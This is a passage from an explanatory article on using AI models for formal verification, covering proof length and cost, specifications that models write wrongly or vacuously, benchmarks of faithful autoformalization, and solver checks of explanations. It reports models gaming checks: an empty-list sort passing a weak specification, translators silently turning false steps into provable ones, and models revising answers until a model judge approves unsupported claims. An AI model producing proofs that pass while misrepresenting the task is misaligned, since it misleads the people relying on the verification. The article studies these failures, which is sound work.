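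Much of the practical value again came from finding bugs. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, and the manual barely covers odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. Anyone proving a theorem about dictionary search has to decide what happens in that case. Bugs found this way can be confirmed by running Python, even if the Lean copy is flawed.

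### What a proof costs

Proofs by models are much longer than proofs by people. OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq for the 123 libraries, with around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions.

| Program | Size | Length of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, proved by people | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 per line of code |
| xv6, proved mostly by agents | 6,657 lines of code | 1.6 million lines | 240 per line of code |
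| A library entry point, proved by Claude | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 lines | 33 per instruction |

A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the last two ratios are closer than they look. The contrast with seL4 is greater, because its proof is much shorter and establishes full agreement with a specification. One reason for the difference in length is that the seL4 proof was about C code, not machine instructions. Another is presumably that people keep proofs short because they have to write and maintain them, while an agent has less reason to look for an elegant argument.

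The length of the proofs matters less than it would in a document for people to read. Leip thinks nobody needs to look at the proofs, and that people should focus on the theorem, the model of the machine and the checker. The model and the checker take work only once, and many proofs can share them. Someone still has to run the checker. The library proofs are almost fourteen times as long in total as the Fermat proof that needed a 500-gigabyte machine, but they are separate theorems, so a user who relies on one library can check only the proofs for that library.

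The best cost figures come from xv6, where agents wrote about 1.27 million lines for less than $3,000 in subscriptions. At that rate, 180 million lines would cost up to $425,000, or about $3,500 per library. This estimate is rough because subscriptions can be much cheaper than paying per use, and the xv6 figure leaves out 102 days of work by two researchers. But even at ten times the price, a library would cost $35,000, which is little compared with the 20 person-years that went into seL4.

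The effort needed to keep a proof up to date is harder to estimate. A theorem about compiled code applies to a particular sequence of bytes. Those bytes change with each new release of the library, and a compiler update may also change them even if the source code stays the same. Much of the old proof may carry over, but somebody has to repair the rest and check it again. For a library that changes every few weeks, these repairs could eventually take more effort than the first proof.

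## Who checks that the specification says what was meant?

Claude's no-crash theorems about 123 libraries needed almost no new specifications, but most requirements are specific to one program, and somebody has to write them in a formal language. Few programmers know how, so the obvious choice is to have the model that writes the code and the proof write the specification too. The verifier then establishes only that the model's program agrees with the model's own specification. If the model misread the request, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still succeed. Somebody therefore still has to judge whether the specification is right, although the proof was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

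Models sometimes copy a program's mistake into the specification they write for it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models by having them write specifications from a requirement in words and a program that didn't meet it. The faulty program satisfied only a minority of these specifications. When it did satisfy one, this was usually because the model had written the program's mistake into the specification, and less often because the specification was merely too weak.

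### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Bursuc and colleagues found a less obvious case in their benchmark. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates, and besides ascending order the specification required this:

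for every x, x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result)

Both the correct result and the empty list satisfy the formula, even though it looks right. For the empty list, the left side is false because no x is in the list, and the right side is false because no x occurs in it exactly once, so the equivalence holds. A model submitted a function that always returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The "exactly once" condition should have been a separate requirement, outside the equivalence.

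A theorem can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because nothing can ever meet its assumptions. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave translation systems some deliberately false steps of reasoning. One was "3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3<sup>x+2</sup> is nine times 3<sup>x</sup>. A system called Kimina translated the step into Lean roughly like this:

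```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. The assumption is therefore impossible, and because anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim becomes provable. When Kimina translated the correct version of the step, it made x a real number, as it should have.

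Other statements are simply not the ones their authors intended. Xena Project gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error would do little harm, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail and look for the reason. An error is more dangerous if it leaves a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one, as with the empty list and the impossible assumption.

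A program specification can be too strict or too loose, in its precondition or its postcondition. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that takes a sorted list and a number k. The function must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k isn't in the list.

| Fault | Example | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict: no repeated numbers | Excludes the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
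| Precondition too loose: the list need not be sorted | Allows the list 3, 2, 3 | A correct binary search fails, because it relies on sorting |
| Postcondition too strict: −1 is never allowed | Rejects −1 when k = 24 is not in the list | Correct programs fail |
| Postcondition too loose: any position of k will do | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the first is 1 | A program that returns a later position can pass |

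A developer will probably notice a fault that makes correct programs fail. Nothing draws attention to the loose postcondition. The strict precondition is noticed only if other verified code calls the function and the verifier can't prove that the list being passed has no repeats.

Specifications written by models often leave out details that the task states. In one example from *VERINA* (2025), numbers are stored as lists of digits, and a model's postcondition omitted the rule against leading zeros. In another, the model wrote `True` as the precondition, which permits every input regardless of the task's constraints.

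### How often models get the statement wrong

No program can compare a specification with what somebody had in mind, so Agarwal and colleagues used tests instead. They had six models write Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. A specification had to accept known valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject known invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex's on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's on 51.1 percent. For the other three models, all open, the figure was between 21 and 26 percent.

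GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve a problem that it had failed to specify correctly. The team looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification and every input had just one correct output. The model solved 153 of them in Python. When it reviewed its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones, or about a quarter.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in mathematics, using 227 statements from four university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated the statements into Lean. Lean accepted the translation as well formed in 87.2 percent of cases, but two model judges both considered it faithful in only 57.7 percent. Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but did not pass both judges, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed a mistake in 54 of them.

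One of these mistakes concerned a nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under multiplication and inverses. If all its members have inverses, the set must contain the identity matrix. The agent's translation left out the condition that every member is invertible. Lean's library assigns every matrix an "inverse", which by convention is the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated assumptions but doesn't contain the identity. One of the three reviewers and one of the model judges gave this translation full marks.

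Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more translations that the judges accepted, but also more with mistakes that a compiler can't find. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number of compiled translations that the judges rejected therefore rose from 9 to 76.

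Newer models are much better at this. In October 2026 the team tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. At least 94 percent of each model's translations compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83 percent of the statements for each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and found a translation mistake in only 4. They attributed most of the others to errors by the judge. Proofs in Lean partly support this conclusion, since they showed that nine pairs of translations GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent.

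These results don't give the new models' true error rate. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and in an earlier trial the reviewing models had missed about one mistake in six. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. Even if a judge's error rate stays fixed, its rejections become less reliable as the translations improve. Suppose it rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the translations are unfaithful, 79 percent of its rejections are real mistakes. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, 8 percent of its rejections are.

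Nearly all these textbook statements are true, but a translator may also meet false ones, especially if its purpose is to check a model's reasoning. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical solutions and had a model alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If it proves the translation of a false step, the translation is unfaithful, whatever a judge may think of it. (About 2 percent of the alterations may have left the step true.)

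All four systems built specially for translation often turned false steps into provable statements, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. Goedel was the best of the four at translating correct steps, but it was also the most prone to silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. The researchers suspect that silent correction is a side effect of training that rewards provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected steps much less. A good score doesn't guarantee faithfulness, though, because a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1 would score perfectly.

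### When the description fits a different program

Even if a theorem expresses the right requirement, it may be about the wrong program. The Lean copies of CPython carry this risk, as does any formal description that a model writes from ordinary code.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which operations happen to run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs are real, but they deny that such an exercise shows the code to be correct. Claude's description is an interpretation of the code. It may leave out what happens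 after an error, and the proofs will pass all the same. (Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the point.)

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, measured how well such descriptions match the code. They asked models to describe eleven real systems in TLA+. The simplest was a spinlock, a lock that a waiting thread keeps trying to take until it succeeds. The largest had more than 5,000 lines of code. To check a description, the team had the real system log its actions as it ran, and then tested whether the description allowed the same sequence. The score was

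conformance = (logged kinds of action that the description reproduces without error) / (all logged kinds of action)

According to Tolmach and Klaus, leading models scored close to 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on conformance. When the team asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a distributed database, implements the Raft protocol, Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which was well formed and sensible but had little to do with Etcd. The team's later SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, treats describing Etcd and describing Raft as different problems, because a description of Etcd has to capture how it divides its work into steps.

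Another description, of the coordination service ZooKeeper, stored election votes as a set. The real code uses a table in which a server's new vote replaces its old one. If a server votes for A and then for B, the set contains both votes, but the table contains only the vote for B. The description can therefore reach states that ZooKeeper never reaches. SIGOPS also reports that other descriptions failed to reach states that the real system always reaches.

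If a description includes everything the real system can do, plus some behaviour that is impossible, a safety property proved for the description also holds for the system. The extra behaviour can only cause false alarms. But if the description leaves out something the system can do, the proof may miss the case in which the system fails.

The average of 46 percent probably understates what current tools can do, since coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did significantly better. One way to avoid relying on a model's reading is to prove theorems about the compiled bytes, as Claude did for the 123 libraries. Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules based on the definition of the programming language. Such a translator can also have bugs, but correcting a rule corrects every translation that used it.

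If a person or an AI model wrote the description, a developer can test it against the real program, as Cedar's team does. Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* describes a similar project for software that decides which messages between blockchains are valid. Its engineers wrote a Dafny model of the core logic by hand during a 10-week extension to an audit. They then used AI to help generate inputs and compare the Dafny model with the production code.

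### Catching a bad specification

The most obvious remedy is for a person to read the specification. Any mathematician who knows Lean would see the error in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros. Only a person can say what was intended, but readers easily miss a contradiction between assumptions that each look reasonable.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes such a case, a statement about the zeros of a function, formalized from a mathematical reference work. The team checked the formal statement by translating it back into words and comparing the result with the original. The statement passed as faithful even though two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The team now also replaces each theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions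 contradict each other. A proof of Kimina's theorem would probably fail this check, because a proof from the impossible assumption would also work with 52 in place of 51.

For a program, a developer can look for one realistic input that satisfies the precondition. Finding one rules out a vacuous theorem but doesn't reveal a weak postcondition. For example, the faulty specification for removing duplicates has no contradictory assumptions.

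Tests need wrong outputs to catch weak postconditions. Agarwal and colleagues converted each specification into a small program that accepts or rejects a given input and output. They got many of their wrong outputs from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants had designed to break each other's solutions. The average problem had 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. With only the valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate would have been 76.6 percent. Adding the invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered it to 57.8 percent, so ordinary test cases would have missed many loose specifications.

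Few software projects have a collection of known wrong outputs, but a developer can instead insert faults into a correct program and count how many of the faulty versions the verifier rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows that this count can overstate how much a specification checks. Its example is a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. A model's specification covered only lowercase letters and required only that each become some uppercase letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would have passed. The specification scored 0.36 on a measure of this kind. A postcondition of `true`, which requires nothing, scored 0.09 because the verifier had rejected one faulty version for an unrelated reason.

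De Moura's proposal to use a slow, simple program as the specification avoids many of these faults. For sorting without duplicates, the simple program could insert each number into its place in a new list unless that number is already there. A fast version that always returned an empty list would not match it on any non-empty input. The author can also run the simple program on any input and check the answer. However, this kind of specification is too strict for tasks with several acceptable answers, and its author may still have misunderstood the task.

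Another approach is to make the specification readable to the user. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) introduces Astrogator, a system that checks generated code for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically. Astrogator translates the user's request into a formal query with phrases such as `environment at /user/home/venv`. If the user accepts the query, a verifier checks the generated code against it. The user can thus catch a misunderstanding before it reaches the code. This approach depends on a query language designed for one narrow kind of task, in which short phrases can have exact meanings.

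A user who approves a query may also fail to notice what it leaves out. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes agents building whole systems from written specifications. One specification gave a memory budget of 8 GB. Its author didn't say that the program should leave some of that memory free, because any reasonable programmer would do so anyway. The paper concludes that a person's specification of a complex system will always be incomplete, and it calls for a building process that brings such unstated requirements to light.

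*Clover* (2023) automates part of the comparison. It starts with a function, its formal annotations and a short description in words. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the annotations. A model then writes new code from the annotations alone, and Clover tests whether it is equivalent to the original. If the only annotation for an absolute-value function is that the result is at least zero, the new code may do something different, which shows that the annotation is too weak. Clover also has a model regenerate the description from the annotations and the annotations from the description, and does the same with the description and the code. These checks find disagreements between the three texts, but the texts may still agree if one model wrote them all from the same misreading of the request.

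### Is a specification easier to check than code?

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people should check the question and leave the answer to the verifier. The case is strong for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement fits on one line and Anthropic's proof has 13 million lines. It is weaker for software, where the alternative to reading the specification is usually reading the code, which is much shorter than the proof.

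For some programs, the specification is still much shorter than the code. It takes one line to state that lean-zip's decompressor reverses its compressor, and Cedar's Lean version is about a ninth as long as its Rust engine. But the specification for the maximum of two integers has three conditions, while the code is a single comparison, so reading the specification instead saves no work. The same is probably true of tax software, because its specification would have to contain every rule the program applies.

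A short statement can also depend on long definitions. Xena Project describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's mathematics library. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, about 5,600 of which contain the essential definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these carefully.

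The author thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the groups were defined incorrectly, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would have failed, just as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fails if the statement allows zeros. A successful proof is good evidence against accidental errors that make a theorem false. It is much weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove, and a system under pressure to produce a proof is more likely to end up with that kind of error.

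Even experts find it slow to compare a formal text with its original, and they disagree about the results. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four specialists in Lean and mathematics spent about eight person-months marking where formal texts depart from their originals. They also had to supply the definitions needed to understand each one. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of cases. Checks in Lean later showed that at least three translations accepted by a majority of reviewers were unfaithful. One omitted the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

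Some of the work is deciding questions the request leaves open, rather than translating it. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several threads use at once. Before proving it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations happen in a single step, and what happens if memory runs out. A programmer who writes the code directly also settles these questions, perhaps without noticing. Having to settle them explicitly can expose mistakes, as it did with `kill` in xv6. When Klaus wrote a Lean specification for part of the Linux kernel's container isolation, the work revealed a parsing bug, and the team sent in a fix.

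Checking the specification may therefore take as much skill as checking the code, but it leaves the reader with less to worry about. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an attacker can still exploit differences between the specification and the world, but a proof rules out differences between the specification and the program. Once people have checked a formal version of the zlib standard, it can also be used for every program that claims to follow the standard, and it doesn't change when a model rewrites the code.

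## Can an explanation in words be verified?

A machine-checked proof of a program does not cover the model's explanation of that program. Suppose a model writes this about its invoice function: "Stable sorts keep equal items in their original order. This function uses a stable sort, so invoices with the same due date stay in the order they arrived." A reader who relies on this text assumes that its statements are true, that the conclusion follows from them, that the text describes what the function does, and that reading it will help. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. The remark about stable sorts is true and the conclusion follows, but the function may not use a stable sort.

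Proof works best for checking an explanation's reasoning, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a question of logic. A proof can establish that a statement is true only by deriving it from premises that somebody already accepts. If the statement describes how a program or model behaves, the proof also requires that program or model in a form that a solver or proof assistant can analyse. A proof can't establish whether an explanation is helpful, because that depends on the reader.

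### One short argument, step by step

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check a model's reasoning by translating it into logic one sentence at a time and passing the formulas to the SMT solver Z3. In their example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and a model argues:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
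2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Therefore Charlie qualifies in 2023.

A language model translates the opening sentence as

birthYear(charlie) = 2005 and livesWith(charlie, bob) and parent(bob, charlie)

Nothing established so far implies this, so the system looks for a premise that does, and finds one in the question. The next sentence becomes age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The solver can't derive that from the year of birth, because it has no idea what an age is. The language model therefore proposes a premise from common sense:

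for every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The rule about children 18 or younger follows from the document's broader rule about children under 21, and the conclusion follows from everything before it. The result is a proof and a list of the premises a reader has to accept.

If the model had written that Charlie is at most 15, the solver could report only that the step lacks support with these premises, although Feng and colleagues write that their system would report a contradiction. The formulas give Charlie's age an upper limit but no lower one, so they are all consistent with a ten-year-old Charlie born in 2005. To show that the step is false, the solver would need another premise, age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1, which makes Charlie at least 17. People supply premises like this without noticing, so an argument that seems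 complete to a reader can fail a formal check.

### Where the premises come from

An earlier system, Explanation-Refiner, shows that an argument's validity is weak evidence that its claims are true. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system has models explain why one sentence implies another. For example, "a smiling woman is playing the violin" implies "a woman is playing an instrument" because a violin is an instrument. The system turns the explanation into an axiom for the proof assistant Isabelle, which then tries to prove the implication. If the proof fails, the model is given the failed step and revises its explanation, up to ten times.

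With GPT-4, these revisions raised the share of valid explanations from 36 to 84 percent on a dataset where a one-sentence explanation is enough. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that need longer explanations, the share rose from 12 to 55 percent and from 2 to 37 percent. A successor, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), needed an average of 3.0 rounds on one of these sets, compared with 4.31 for Explanation-Refiner.

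Isabelle treats the explanation as an axiom, so it doesn't check whether the explanation is true. It would also accept "A violin is a kind of piano, and a piano is an instrument". People who read the revised explanations found few false statements. On one dataset, 1.8 percent of GPT-4's explanations contained one, such as "all tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false for snakes. Some other explanations were valid only because they repeated the premise and the conclusion in different words.

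VeriCoT has a model judge whether each premise is acceptable. Across three datasets, the model accepted 84 to 93 percent of the premises from common sense and 87 to 96 percent of those attributed to a source. Checking whether the explanation is true therefore still depends on a model's opinion. But judging one general sentence about ages and birth years is much easier than judging a whole argument, and a person can do it too.

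### How often the checks are right

Feng and colleagues compared the answers whose reasoning passed their check with all the answers the model gave.

| Dataset | Correct among all answers | Reasoning that passed | Correct among answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, small sets of artificial rules | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% |
| SARA, tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% |

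The gain, as Lu and colleagues define it, is 18 percentage points for artificial rules, 7 for tax law and 3 for biomedicine. These figures are based on correct final answers, so they don't measure how often the reasoning was sound. Most failures were steps for which the system couldn't find adequate premises. When the model revised its reasoning using the solver's feedback, the three pass rates rose to 60, 25 and 33 percent, and the accuracy of the answers that passed changed by at most four points. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models presumably translate better.

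Amazon sells a similar service for chatbots that answer questions about company policies. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A model first translates the whole policy into formulas, which the company's experts can correct. Three models then independently translate each question and answer. If their translations agree, a solver checks whether the answer follows from the policy.

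The example is a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Anyone can buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, in units of five, and use it for up to half of the admission fee, but using it caps the discount at 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough.

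- Without credit, the fee is 37.50 × 0.6 + 10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax.
- With 15 credits, the fee is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The credits cost $9 and cover $15 of it, which leaves $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax.

The senior can therefore get in with six cents to spare. The solver returned this combination as a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's wrong answer and gave plausible reasons.

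The average results are less impressive. The team tested the service on 563 answers about 59 documents, three times each. They made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, and nobody had corrected the translated policies.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct among approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
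| Amazon's service, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Three model judges, unanimous | 32.4% | 5.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", but in this test the service failed to approve 85 percent of the correct responses. The paper reports 99.4 percent for what it calls soundness, meaning that 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. The service approved only 179 answers, so about one in eighteen of its approvals was wrong. The solver's deductions are exact, so the errors almost certainly entered during translation.

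The service has a clearer advantage when a model keeps revising its answer until the checker accepts it. The test set contained 14 questions that the documents don't answer, so approving any answer to them was a mistake. After up to ten rounds, the service approved an answer to one of these questions, a panel of three model judges approved answers to nine, and a single model judge approved answers to all 14. A model can evidently get an unsupported claim past another model much more easily than past a solver, even if both checks begin with a model reading the text.

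### What goes wrong in translation

Correcting the translated policy by hand helps considerably. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections to the translation raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none, in a test of 62 statements.

One correction concerned exceptions. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later it grants refunds to some of them, including those the airline refused to let board. A human reader takes the later passage as an exception. The model had translated the two passages as separate rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other, and the service classified a correct answer about denied boarding as impossible.

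Some smaller errors do more damage. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) has one model write an argument in words that a loop invariant holds and another translate the argument into logic. Researchers inspected 108 translated steps by hand and found that the translator sometimes wrote a program's instruction to add 1 to x as the formula x = x + 1. No number satisfies that equation, so it is an impossible assumption like the one in Kimina's theorem. A correct translation needs separate names for the old and new values, as in x′ = x + 1. Mistranslations waste time in this system but can't make the final result unsound, a protection that a free-standing explanation lacks.

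There is also no single correct translation. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) points out that a formula can be right or wrong only relative to a chosen vocabulary, the intended meaning of each term, and a background theory. In the argument about Charlie, for example, somebody has to decide whether "lives with" covers a student who comes home for the holidays.

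A failed check therefore doesn't show whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the translation, and recent systems try to separate the two. *Prove What You Can* (2026) checks each step on its own and leaves out those it can't translate or prove, instead of counting them as errors. *SymDiag* (2026) restates each step independently of the translation and flags steps where the restatement and the translation differ. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a formula back into words, translate those words into logic again, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch is a useful warning, but as with Clover, both versions can contain the same misreading.

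### A correct theorem beside a faulty text

When mathematicians publish a formal proof alongside an ordinary paper, Lean checks only the formal proof, though a reader can easily assume that it has checked both. OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. According to Xena Project, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a lesser result.

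Even when the theorem is the same, the proof may be different. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, take the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this, based on the factorisation

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 the right-hand side is −1, but p(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the Lean version would have wrongly concluded that the original argument was sound.

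The usual procedure encourages this. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and the kernel doesn't compare the code with the text. If the written argument is wrong, the model can get its code accepted only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a solution and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from:

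- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖<sub>m</sub> ≤ C ‖F‖<sub>m+4</sub>
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖<sub>m</sub> ≤ K ‖F‖<sub>m+5</sub>

The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound on a pressure term by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. These differences matter to someone who wants to use the lemma in other work or learn from the paper why the theorem is true.

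Meta had a worse version of this problem in the spring of 2026, when it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Its researchers had left most of the checking for faithfulness to other models. The project reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a member of the Lean community who could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

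*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' written proofs into Lean and marks each step as verified or not. If the translation silently repaired a flawed step, the student would see the step marked as verified and learn nothing from the mistake. The tool therefore shows its interpretation of each step in ordinary language, so that the student can check whether it matches what they meant.

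Models write those displays too, so they can be wrong. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes producing the text from the formal code by fixed rules, which removes the risk of a model describing a theorem incorrectly. But the method can't check text that already exists. The paper notes that there is no automatic way to compare an original statement with its formalisation, because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition.

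### Does ambiguity put faithful translation out of reach?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could ever translate mathematical text faithfully in every case. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub>. For one of them, p, it defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub>) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers.
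2. It then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
3. If m exists, the remark is simple algebra. If there is no such number, r is undefined and the remark has no faithful translation.
4. A translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a refusal, must therefore determine whether m exists.
5. When k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine this for every polynomial, even if it could look up whether any given program eventually stops.

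The last step builds on the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions. The question about m is harder because answering it means deciding whether there is some n for which the equation has no whole-number solutions. Bastounis and colleagues then construct similar definitions with more and more layers of "there is" and "for every", and each layer makes the question harder. This is the basis for their claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

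They also show how a translator can go wrong without any warning from Lean. Let p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, the equation p = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so m doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes m equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though m is undefined in the textbook for this p.

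The mathematics may be right, but the third step is open to doubt. A translator could write:

for every n, if n is the smallest number for which p = 0 has no solution, and r = 1/(n + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

Lean can prove this by algebra for any polynomial, whether or not m exists. If the textbook also implies that m exists, the translator can write that down as a separate claim and leave it unproved. Neither formula is hard to produce. The undecidable part is whether the claim of existence is true, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide the truth of every mathematical statement. (Bertrand Russell suggested something similar for ordinary language in 1905. He read "the present King of France is bald" as including the claim that there is such a king, which makes the sentence false instead of meaningless.)

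Bastounis and colleagues could reply that the author took the existence of m for granted and didn't write a conditional. That is a good objection to a translation that hides the condition, as the one with the default value does, but a much weaker objection to one that states the condition explicitly.

Like Rice's theorem, the result applies only to a procedure that always answers and is never wrong. A translator may decline to answer or ask the author what they meant. Bastounis and colleagues allow for this when they write that a translator must sometimes answer "I don't know."

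Most ambiguity in explanations is about what the writer meant. The airline's policy offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway. Even a machine that could answer every mathematical question couldn't settle this without asking the airline. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) separates such cases, where two different translations are both faithful, from translation mistakes.

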